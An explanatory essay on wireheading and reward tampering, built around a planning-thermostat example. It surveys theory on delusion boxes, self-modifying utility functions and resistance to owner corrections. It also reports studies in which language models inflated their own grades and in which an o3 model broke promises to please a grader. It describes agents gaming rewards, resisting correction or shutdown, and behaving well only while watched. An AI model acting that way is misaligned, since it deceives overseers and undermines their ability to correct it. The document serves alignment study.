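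The sum runs over all possible observations o. The value of a history is its utility, weighted by how far in the future the history ends, plus the value of the best next action. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility functions and how they weight the future.

The first is a reinforcement-learning agent, which seeks reward. Each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the total over a fixed number of future steps. It can program the box to turn every reward into 1, but it may not be sure that the box exists. Let P(DB) be the probability it gives to the box, and r the average reward it could get without using it. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if not, so the attempt is worth at least P(DB). If it doesn't try, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if not. Using the box is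 therefore sure to be better when

P(DB) > P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB))

P(DB) × (2 − r) > 1

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r)

When r is 0.5, the agent will use the box once it is more than 67% sure that the box exists. When r is 0.9, the figure is 91%. The agent may switch sooner, because these figures assume that a world without a box could offer full reward. If the agent expected an average reward of r in that world too, and nothing from a failed attempt to use the box, it would switch as soon as P(DB) exceeded r. Doing well at the real task delays the switch but prevents it only if r is 1, because exploration can bring P(DB) as close to 1 as necessary.

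In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) prove a related result for agents that can always get the maximum reward by tampering. They also report that two small language models inflated their own grades when those grades were their reward.

The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the score. Suppose reaching the goal takes five steps in the real world, but the box can display success after one. The real route is worth 1/32 and the box is worth P(DB)/2, where P(DB) is the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. The agent therefore uses the box if P(DB) is greater than 1/16.

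The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for every observation it predicts correctly. The world is complicated, so the agent will often predict it wrongly, whereas the box can produce the same observation forever. Ring and Orseau add that the agent would make fewer mistakes learning that the box exists than learning how the rest of the world works.

These last two agents blind themselves because they have to replace what they see. The reward-seeking agent overwrites only the reward and can still observe everything else, including threats to the box. In a second model, Ring and Orseau let the world alter the agent's program. They argue that, in a simplified case, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its program. Similarly, if the planning thermostat looked several hours ahead, it would have a reason to stop anyone from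 unplugging the lamp.

### The agent that avoids the box

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can by some future date. It writes the box's program, so the box's output tells it nothing new. As long as it sees only that output, it can't rule out any world that contains a delusion box, whatever else that world contains. Looking at the real world would rule out some of them, so the agent doesn't use the box all the time, though it might use it occasionally. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows how its environment behaves, and they expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn this.

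*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the argument assumes the agent can't program the box to produce random observations. Random observations are hard to predict, and an agent can mistake that for learning. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on software for simulating agents of this family, tested several in a 10 × 10 grid with a source of random noise next to the starting square. Two agents that sought improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise. Another, which sought observations that would change its beliefs about which world it was in, explored normally. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter designed this last kind of agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) and showed that it does not treat noise as information. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) likewise attributes the failure to rewarding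 agents for finding unpredictable observations rather than for telling possible worlds apart.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But most jobs aren't about learning. A knowledge-seeking thermostat would have no reason to keep a room at 20 °C, and might vary the temperature to see what happened.

These results are theoretical and concern agents that nobody can build. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident that the box exists. A real program might never find such a box, or might not plan far enough ahead to use it.

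*AIXIjs* includes a small demonstration of that second limit. One square in the grid let the agent change its sensors so that every reward became about ten million billion, the largest whole number the software could safely handle. At first, the agent searched normally for a square that gave ordinary rewards. It could plan only six steps ahead, and when the sensor-changing square came within that range, it went straight there. After that, every action earned the maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

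### Scoring a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes that an agent first learn a model of its environment and then calculate its utility from that model. He arrived at this idea by thinking about his dogs, which were out of sight. He believed they were resting in the kitchen, so he judged that they were reasonably happy. That judgement depended on his model of the world, not on what he could see at that moment. Watching a film would change what he saw, but he would know it was make-believe, so it wouldn't change his mind about the dogs.

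In simplified form, the agent calculates

utility = Σ P(z | history, model) × u(z)

where z is a possible state of the world, including the parts the agent can't see, and u(z) is how good that state is. The history contains the agent's actions as well as its observations. If the planning thermostat has switched on the lamp, its model can take that into account and estimate the room at 5 °C even though the sensor reads 20.

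In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a true-or-false variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. If it watches the variable, it can be certain of three predictions in four and has an even chance of getting the other right, for an average of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it keeps its delusion box on, it can't see the variable and averages only 0.5. Because the model includes the box, a false observation of success doesn't raise the score.

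This agent avoids the box because it needs fresh information, though sometimes only a little. In the example, one observation every four steps is enough. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would not need to keep observing. The box would then neither lower nor raise its score.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that agents of this kind never delude themselves. The approach also requires the designer to specify what matters before the agent has learned its model. If the utility function is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent must find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and his health, and it may find no match or the wrong one.

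### Fake diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same problem in terms of a *reward function*, the rule that turns information about a situation into the number an agent maximises. An agent could alter the rule itself, for example by rewriting its source code, or it could feed the rule false information. The paper calls the second *RF-input tampering* and defines it as changing the relationship between the task and the reward function's observations beyond the range the designer intended. A robot that changes its camera's view by turning its head normally stays within that range, but a self-driving car that uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived goes beyond it.

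In one example, an agent moves around a grid and is meant to push diamonds into a goal area. It sees only four nearby squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its most recent view of the goal area. Each visit to a special square adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The grid contains only one real diamond, so the agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible squares with fakes and then going to the goal area.

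If an agent shares a camera with its reward function, tampering with the camera also impairs the agent's own view, which it needs to navigate. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can tamper with that camera and still see clearly, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper.

Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. With *history-based rewards*, the reward depends on every action and observation so far, not just the latest observation. In the grid, the reward function could give reward only if the agent moved one step up, then one step right, and stopped, which is the best way to deliver the real diamond. A detour to collect fakes would break this sequence and get no reward. Such a reward function exists whenever some fixed rule for choosing actions based on the history reliably does the task. But a designer who knew that rule could program the agent to follow it directly.

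A more useful version would recognise a completed task however the agent did it. For the thermostat, it could check the record of commands and discount any rise in the reading caused by the lamp. Watermark detectors in industrial plants similarly compare commands with readings. The designer would still need to know how the lamp affects the sensor, and would need a separate correction for every other trick the planner might find.

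*Belief-based rewards* adapt Hibbard's proposal. The reward function takes the agent's summary of its beliefs about the world as its input, so the designer doesn't have to interpret the whole history. If the agent knows that it taped four pictures to its lens, its beliefs can still include the real diamond's position, which the reward function can use.

### What belief-based rewards need

The agent's beliefs have to track what its task is about, which here is the real diamonds. Representing them helps a model predict observations only if they affect something the agent might later see. In the grid they do, since the first views are accurate and trying to add a fifth fake removes all the fakes. If the fakes had been there from the start and never came off, the agent might have no way to learn where the real diamonds were.

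The same applies to the lamp. If it sometimes turns off, the reading falls back to the room's temperature, and a model has to track that temperature to predict the drop. If the lamp has been on since the thermostat was installed, the planner may never learn that its readings are 15 degrees too high.

The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched from the first model to the second, as could happen through retraining, a reward function made for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

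The table shows what happens to the planning thermostat when either requirement fails. The designer intends to score the thermostat by the room's temperature.

| What the model predicts the lamp will warm | What the reward function reads | Heater | Lamp | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor only | Room temperature | −3 | −15.1 | Heater |
| The whole room | Room temperature | −3 | −0.1 | Lamp |
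| The sensor only | Sensor temperature, by mistake | −3 | −0.1 | Lamp |

In the second row, the planner's model is wrong about the lamp. In the third, the model correctly predicts that the room will stay cold, but the reward function uses the wrong part of the model. In both cases, the planner would appear to the designer to have a model-based goal but would still choose the lamp.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) responds to worries about false beliefs by arguing that an agent with an inaccurate model will run into much simpler trouble than self-delusion, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. This is true of large errors, but small ones can also get a planner into trouble. A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted score, so it is likely to pick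 a plan whose results its model overestimates. For example, a thermostat whose model was wrong only about the lamp could work well for years before it tried the lamp.

An agent might also change the model that its reward function uses. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that accounts for future changes to its model may have a reason to prevent them, even when they would improve the model. If the agent instead plans as though it will always use its current model, it has no reason to interfere with updates. This result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

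### Learning the goal from rewards

Few designers could say where a neural network stores "the temperature of the room", let alone "human happiness". Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, therefore propose an agent that treats rewards as evidence about an unknown goal. This alone doesn't remove the incentive to tamper, because the agent can manufacture evidence for a goal that is easy to achieve.

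They illustrate this with a chess agent that can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1. If it loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to 1, it will conclude that losing was the goal, so it gives this plan a value of 1.

To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow only actions for which the agent's predicted rewards match its current beliefs about the goal. Under those beliefs, losing has a 1 in 3 chance of earning a reward of 1. Tampering would make that reward certain, so the rule forbids it. Losing without tampering is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

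In a toy simulation, an ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a sensor setting that reported the maximum reward. Under most simulation settings, the restricted agent could choose only undistorted sensors. The theory covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to extend it to longer sequences. The restriction also removes only the incentive to tamper, so the agent could still distort its sensor by accident.

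The reward itself could also be the goal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied people, and that no observation can refute this. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains the idea with a "magic box" that displays a number, which a camera reads and passes on as reward. The agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To test which one matters, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which supports the hypothesis that the camera's number matters, and this hypothesis leads to tampering.

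Everitt and Hutter recognise that some of the goals their agent considers might directly favour self-delusion. The designer would have to exclude these goals in advance or give them very little weight, because the rewards won't rule them out.

### Domes around the barometers

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *Defining AI wireheading*, imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for increasing air pressure. It could rewrite its reward counter, threaten the people who decide its reward, or set every barometer in the world to show high pressure. Armstrong calls all of these *wireheading*, a loose term that here covers changes to the reward as well as to the sensors. He also applies the term to an AI that builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air.

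Every barometer is accurate, so the domes differ from a faulty sensor. As with the thermostat's lamp, the readings are misleading only because the designer cared about the air further away.

Armstrong defines wireheading as manipulating a "narrow measurement channel" so that it no longer measures the intended goal. The channel has to be much smaller than the thing it measures, so putting one dome around the whole planet and pumping in extra air would be an odd way of doing the job but wouldn't be wireheading. If the small domes gradually grew and merged into that one, the AI's behaviour would pass from clear wireheading to clear success with no obvious point of change.

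A designer might want higher air pressure only where people live, in which case a dome over each city would achieve the goal. A designer who wanted to change the whole atmosphere would regard the same domes as cheating. If the designer wanted only high barometer readings, perhaps to win a contest, even small domes would be fine. The city domes are a counterexample to the objection, raised by a commenter on *Defining AI wireheading*, that the in-between cases wouldn't arise because no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes.

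Armstrong also considers an AI that raises the pressure by filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide. He doesn't count this as wireheading, since it changes the world on the same scale as the goal. In the thermostat comparison, this AI reaches its target by changing the world, and scoring it by an accurate model of air pressure wouldn't prevent that. The designer would have to specify that people must still be able to breathe.

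Belief-based rewards don't rule out the small domes either. If the designer wrote "raise the pressure at every weather station", the AI could build the domes, correctly believe that the pressure at every station had risen, and receive full reward from a function that read those beliefs correctly.

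## An agent that can rewrite its own goal

The planning thermostat could run its heater or switch on a lamp beside its sensor, but it couldn't change its target. Suppose it can now change the target too. The room is at 5 °C, the target is 20 °C, and the planner scores plans by the room's actual temperature, so the lamp doesn't help. Heating the room to 20 °C carries a penalty of 3. Changing the target to 5 °C carries no penalty but leaves the room cold.

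The edit scores 0 under the new target, which the cold room already matches, and −15 under the old one. Heating scores −3 either way because it doesn't change the target. So the planner's choice depends on which target it uses to judge the future.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves results about three theoretical agents that can change their own utility functions at any step. The *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then. The *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its own behaviour as if edits to that function had no effect on what it does. The *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts that after an edit it will pursue the new goal.

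| Plan | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the target at 20 and heat | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Change the target to 5 | 0 | −3 | −15 |

The ignorant agent values the edit at −3 because it expects to heat the room to 20 °C afterwards anyway. The two plans tie, so it may pick either. If it picks the edit, it will have a target of 5 °C at the next step and leave the heater off, which is worth −15 by its original target. A tiny penalty for editing would break the tie, but the agent could still change its target as a side effect of doing something useful.

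The hedonistic agent gains by the edit, rather like the runner who lowers a target only because missing it hurts. It can do better still. With the target at 5, an error would return on a colder night, but a utility function that gives every outcome the top score would never produce one. Everitt and colleagues prove that no plan beats this. In their model each step is worth between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is a number below 1. The most that any plan can score is therefore

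1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 10 if γ is 0.9. An agent whose utility function always returns 1 gets exactly this total, whatever it does in the world. For a thermostat, the equivalent is the clamp that makes the target follow the reading.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that permanently sets its utility function to 1. After that, it has no reason to play well, and it may care only about stopping anyone from changing the function back. Everitt and colleagues consider this the worst case, since an agent that cares only about surviving could be hard to switch off. They also say that an agent that has changed its utility function this way might not care whether it survives, and they don't work out which conditions lead to which result.

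They prove that the ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification. An ignorant agent that plans perfectly by its own standard may therefore damage its own circuits at any moment. Designers are likely to build such an agent if they think of it as separate from the world it acts on.

The result for the realistic agent is more reassuring. If it starts with the best policy by its original goal, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by that goal in all the situations it actually meets. It can still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster. In the proof, the agent gives every possible observation some chance of occurring, so switching to a policy that would act worse after even one of them lowers its expected score, and it rejects the switch.

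This theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which a real system might have to find out by trying. It also measures success by the original goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it is "nearly tautological" for a realistic agent to do well by that measure.

### Judging the future by the present goal

The realistic agent's way of scoring plans, *current-goal evaluation*, appeared earlier in Schmidhuber (2003). *Gödel Machines* describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including its utility function. It makes a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite has higher expected utility, as defined by its current code, than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the program doesn't automatically take the first improvement it finds. A thermostat of this kind would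 not change its target to 5, because under its current goal that change scores −15 and leaving the target alone scores −3.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from the previous year, argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would try to protect its utility function. An agent that loves books would avoid a change that made it want to burn them, since its future self would then work against everything it now values. Omohundro gives three exceptions:

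- The utility function may refer to itself. An agent that wants its stored utility function to have the value zero can get what it wants by changing it.
- The function may take up so much storage that deleting parts the agent never expects to use is worthwhile.
- The agent may gain from letting others see that its goals have changed. If it adds a desire to retaliate even at its own expense, and its rivals can see this, they may leave it alone.

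An agent that scores its model of the world has a reason to avoid the delusion box. Hibbard proves part of the argument by showing that, under certain assumptions, such an agent also won't rewrite its utility function into one that favours the box. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that nothing outside the agent can read or alter its program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. The first assumption matters because an agent whose discount rate varied could disagree with its future self about what to do, and might gain by restricting that self's choices. The second excludes Omohundro's agent, whose desire for revenge is visible to others.

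The third assumption, that an agent changes itself only for a strict gain, is enough to make even an ignorant agent leave its goal alone, because every edit ties with making no change. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption. Their realistic agent can break ties in any way, and any change it makes is still harmless when judged by its original goal.

### Why the delusion box still works

Ring and Orseau remark in a footnote that Schmidhuber's design would not prevent an agent from using the delusion box. The box changes what the agent observes and leaves its goal unchanged. A planning thermostat that scores plans by its sensor reading rather than the room's temperature already prefers the lamp under its current target of 20. Current-goal evaluation does not change that preference, and it gives the planner a reason to resist anyone who tries to make it score the room's temperature, because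 it would then give up the lamp.

Schmidhuber describes a similar case. In some environments, a machine gets the most reward by repeating one action that stimulates its pleasure centre, as fast as possible and for ever. His program might then keep its utility function intact but delete most of its other software, including the part that searches for proofs, because that software only slows it down.

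The wording of the goal therefore matters as much as its protection. Omohundro considers a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to maximize the counter, it can add to the counter without playing. He thinks the problem disappears if the goal refers to what should happen in the world, though the agent's model of the world may still be wrong. Everitt and colleagues make the same reservation about their own theorem. Their realistic chess agent will not edit its utility function, but the proof does not rule out the agent altering the chess program to report a win.

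### The owner's changes

An agent that protects its goal from its own edits has the same reason to protect it from other people's. Suppose the thermostat's owner decides that 18 °C would be warm enough and wants to lower the target from 20 °C. The penalty for heating is 0.2 per degree, so raising the room from 5 °C to 20 °C scores −3. Heating it only to 18 °C reduces that penalty to 2.6, but a realistic planner still uses the old target and adds a penalty of 2 because the room is 2 degrees too cold. It therefore scores the change at −4.6 and would accept a further penalty of up to 1.6 to prevent it.

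| | Allow the change to 18 | Prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | −2.6 | −3 |
| Ignorant | −3 | −3 |
| Realistic | −4.6 | −3 |
| Owner, who wants 18 | −2.6 | −5 |

The hedonistic planner would rate the owner's change favorably, though it would rate a target of 5 even higher. The ignorant planner predicts that it will heat the room to 20 whatever happens to the dial, so it has no reason to interfere.

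The realistic planner loses 0.8 for each degree by which the owner lowers the target, which is the lost degree minus the saving on heating. It would give up as much as 4 to prevent a change from 20 to 15. The further the original target is from what the owner wants, the harder this planner will work to keep it, even though larger mistakes are more important to correct.

Everitt and colleagues list this as a drawback of realistic agents, though their model covers only changes that an agent makes to itself. They mention two other drawbacks. If the designers intended the utility function to change as the agent learned what people want, a realistic agent would have a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It might also remove any rule that makes it explore, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the expected score.

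Researchers disagree about how far the conclusion applies to agents in general. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the related argument that agents will resist being switched off because staying on helps with almost any goal. An agent usually has several goals, and something that helps with one may harm the others, so the argument depends on assumptions about what the goals are and how much each one counts. The same is true of the argument that an agent will keep its goal. If the thermostat also got 2 points for letting its owner set the target, it would score the change to 18 at −2.6 and allow it. It would still resist a change to 15, which would score −5 even with the bonus.

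*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who considered agents with randomly selected desires. He found that rationality biases such agents towards certain choices, including preserving their own desires, but doesn't guarantee those choices. His result therefore weakens Omohundro's claim without reversing it.

### Rocks, diamonds and editable rewards

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues look for agents that neither edit their goals nor resist their users. They study *reward-function tampering*, in which an agent influences its reward function in a way that breaks the conditions its user relied on. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run code of their choosing on the console by making a particular sequence of moves, so an agent that found the bug could set its own score.

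To study the problem, they changed their grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent's reward is now

reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + R × (rocks in the goal area)

where D and R are each 1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but D starts at −1 and R at 1, so the agent initially gets reward for rocks. If it steps on the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip either number by stepping on a square that controls it. The user is counting on the agent not to walk around the user's square and not to touch the controls.

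An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, its reward is then 2, whereas it would be 0 under either the initial settings or the user's settings.

Current-goal evaluation removes the incentive to raise the numbers, but the agent's behavior still depends on what it predicts about itself. One version, like the realistic agent, considers how a new goal would change its future actions, so it avoids both the controls and the user and gathers rocks. Another version plans as though it will follow its present goal to the end, so it sees no reason to go around the user. It sets off to collect rocks, but the user corrects its goal on the way, and it gathers diamonds from then on.

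The second agent does much the same calculation as the ignorant thermostat. In 2016 the thermostat's indifference was a hazard, because it could lead an agent to damage itself. Here the designers choose indifference so that the user can correct the agent. Unlike the thermostat, the agent can know that the user will change its goal, as long as it ignores that knowledge when planning.

The drawback is that a planner of this kind won't protect its goal from accidents either. It would have no reason to stop a visitor from knocking the thermostat's dial down to 5 °C. It also can't prepare for changes to its goal. If the owner lowered the target every night at ten, the planner would still be heating the room to 20 °C at five to ten.

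Some common learning methods may produce one type or the other without anyone intending it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, so its estimates can reflect the effects of a changed goal, and some variants seem to produce agents that consider goal changes. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best available action next, and seems to produce agents that ignore goal changes.

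The claims about both versions depend on assumptions about the reward function.

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails | Which version needs it |
|---|---|---|
| It affects the world only through the agent's actions | The agent changes it to persuade others that it will cooperate | Both |
| It carries no information about what will happen in the world | The agent changes it to learn from the user's reaction | The one that considers goal changes |
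| It scores the state of the world, not its own settings | The agent gains from a change of settings in itself | Both |

Omohundro's vengeful agent breaks the first assumption, and his self-referring utility function breaks the third. The paper acknowledges that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings. People can often see what a system is aiming for, and they treat it accordingly.

### Learning a goal the agent can't influence

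Another approach lets the agent plan for corrections but ensures that it can't gain by steering them. Everitt and colleagues discuss two forms of this *uninfluenceable learning*.

In *direct learning*, the goal is whatever the user really wants, and the user's instructions are evidence about it. If the thermostat gives equal odds to the owner wanting 18 or 20, its best choice is to heat to 18. That scores −2.6 if the owner wants 18 and −4.6 if the owner wants 20, an average of −3.6. If it could find out first, it would score −2.6 or −3, an average of −2.8. It would therefore give up as many as 0.8 points to learn which setting the owner wants, whereas the realistic planner would give up as many as 1.6 to stop the owner from touching the dial. In the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes straight to the user's square.

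Under assumptions much like those in the table, the paper shows that such an agent's only reason to influence the user's instructions is to make them more informative. This is usually welcome, but the paper notes that an agent might get information by forcefully interrogating the user.

Direct learning also depends on how the agent interprets what people do. The agent never observes what the owner wants, so it can't learn from experience how wishes lead to actions, and the designer has to specify that relationship. If the design treats a sudden turn of the dial as a probable accident, the thermostat will ignore the owner even when the turn was deliberate.

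The other form avoids this difficulty by having the agent work out which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and pursue that one. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have asked for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It gains nothing by interfering with the real settings. But it may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. For example, if an owner turned down the dial because of something the thermostat had done, the thermostat might ignore the change.

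Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The agent learns its goal in one of these ways, but ignores the possibility that someone will change the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a fixed goal and the agent will have no reason to object. They add that the same agent could use belief-based rewards to deal with false observations. None of this helps the designer describe a good goal.

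### Whether trained systems fit these types

The agents in these papers keep their goal in a known place and consult it when they plan. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning has no obvious equivalent of the thermostat's dial. Its reward function is usually part of the training program rather than the network. The program adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely, and the network may never receive the reward as an input.

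According to one influential argument, reward shapes a learner without becoming its goal. Reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a heating system got reward for a warm room, training would strengthen its tendency to notice cold and turn on the heater, neither of which requires thinking about reward. If the system later understood that it could trigger its own reward, it would judge that plan by what it had already learned to pursue. It would foresee that triggering the reward would train it to do so again and neglect the room, so it would leave the reward alone. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet few people make that their main aim.

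On this view, a capable trained system would resemble the realistic agent more than the hedonistic one. It would be less likely to tamper with its reward function, but it may also be harder to correct, because a system that refuses reward to keep its goal may refuse its developers' changes for the same reason.

Critics reply that training can produce systems that do aim at reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* points to meta-learning, where the trained network is itself a learner and can pursue reward even if the outer training method only reinforces past actions. Language models also learn about reward and grading from text before reinforcement learning starts, so they can already reason about what a grader will score highly, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it leads to higher reward.

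*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains why the dispute is hard to settle from training results. A system that wants reward, one with habits that happened to earn reward, and one with an unrelated long-term goal can all score well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* regards reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that leads to high scores without roundabout reasoning. Variety in training may also favour it, because working out what the grader rewards helps with every task, while knowing how to keep a room warm helps with only one. *Physics of RL* builds this idea into a toy model, where the advantage depends on whether what the system learns in one setting carries over to others.

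Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested the question in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

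| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Results were similar for questions of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on, while comparisons between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, changed relatively little. The researchers also tested their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and it identified the right one each time on short Python tasks.

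These results count against the idea that trained systems never come to aim at reward. They don't establish that such systems are hedonistic agents, because the experiment measured whose wishes the models followed, not whether they would change the grader if they could. A model might aim for the approval of its present grader and gain nothing from a more lenient one. Or it might aim for the approval of whatever grader it has at the time, in which case it would benefit from replacing a strict grader with a lenient one, which is like changing the thermostat's target to 5.

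Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model may seek approval for the sake of something else, such as avoiding modification. One would expect this of a realistic agent that can't block its owner's changes. For example, a thermostat with a target of 20 could hold the room at 18 while its owner was watching, so that the owner saw no need to turn down the dial, and return to 20 afterwards. Their measure doesn't distinguish this kind of model from one that seeks approval for its own sake, since both do what they think the grader rewards.

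*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once a system is in use, depending on the system's motive. It also acknowledges that the model doesn't cover what happens when an AI reflects on its own goals. The three idealised agents lack this kind of reflection too. Each judges a change of goal by a fixed rule and cannot come to think that the rule itself was a mistake.

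## A learning agent that can reset its own needs

Unlike an idealised agent, which always finds the plan that scores best by its own measure, a trained agent has to discover plans by trial and error and may settle for a poor one. In an experiment from October 2026, small simulated agents had a reward modelled on hunger and an action that made the hunger vanish. The highest-reward plan was to use that action once or twice and still do the task, but hardly any of the agents learned the task.

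### Reward as relief

This kind of reward comes from a theory of animal motivation. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give each bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, a set-point. The *drive* is a number that grows as these variables move away from their set-points, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

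reward = drive before − drive after

A meal therefore rewards a hungry animal but punishes a full one, because it takes the full animal past its set-point. Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal gives less weight to later rewards, maximising reward is the same as minimising its deviations from the set-points, with later deviations also given less weight. If later rewards counted equally, an animal that starved for a week and then ate would get as much total reward as one that ate all week, provided both ended up equally well fed.

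Suppose the drive goes from 0.75 to 0.80, 0.30, 0.40 and finally 0.10. The four rewards are −0.05, 0.50, −0.10 and 0.30. They add up to 0.65, the starting drive minus the final one, because the intermediate values cancel out. The drive can't fall below zero, so no sequence of actions can earn more than 0.75. Discounting doesn't raise this limit, because if the drive rises and then falls again, the relief comes later than the loss and is discounted more.

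The agent in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) has three needs, each a number between 0 (satisfied) and 1. Its drive is the sum of their squares. Each need starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. This is the most reward the agent can get from satisfying its needs in one episode (one attempt at the task).

Some AI safety researchers favour rewards with a limit of this kind. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas and Pyykkö, 2024) proposes safety tests built around bounded goals, and Metoyer cites it for the view that such goals weaken the motive for extreme action. An agent rewarded for every paperclip always gains by making another, whereas an agent with a set-point of 100 paperclips is worse off after making the 101st. Squaring the needs also encourages an agent to attend to whichever need is most pressing, since lowering a need from 0.5 to 0.4 gives a reward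 of 0.09, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0 gives only 0.01.

A limit on the reward doesn't limit the effort an agent might put into securing it. An agent with 100 paperclips could still post guards around them, unless it was penalized for the effort. Metoyer tested a different problem, whether an agent might collect the limited reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

### Two tasks and a reset

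Both tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of simple gridworlds. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. Finishing quickly earns a task reward of nearly 1, finishing on the last allowed step earns 0.1, and failing earns nothing.

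The three needs are meant to guide the agent, and each grows a little at every step. Seeing a view for the first time in an episode lowers the need to explore by 0.1, picking up the key satisfies the need to grasp, and opening the door satisfies the need to open.

MiniGrid also has an action called "done", which normally does nothing in these tasks. In some runs, Metoyer made it set all three needs to zero. Using it at the start of an episode gives the agent the full 0.75 at once. Later uses only recover what the agent has lost while its needs grew, so repeating the action doesn't raise the total.

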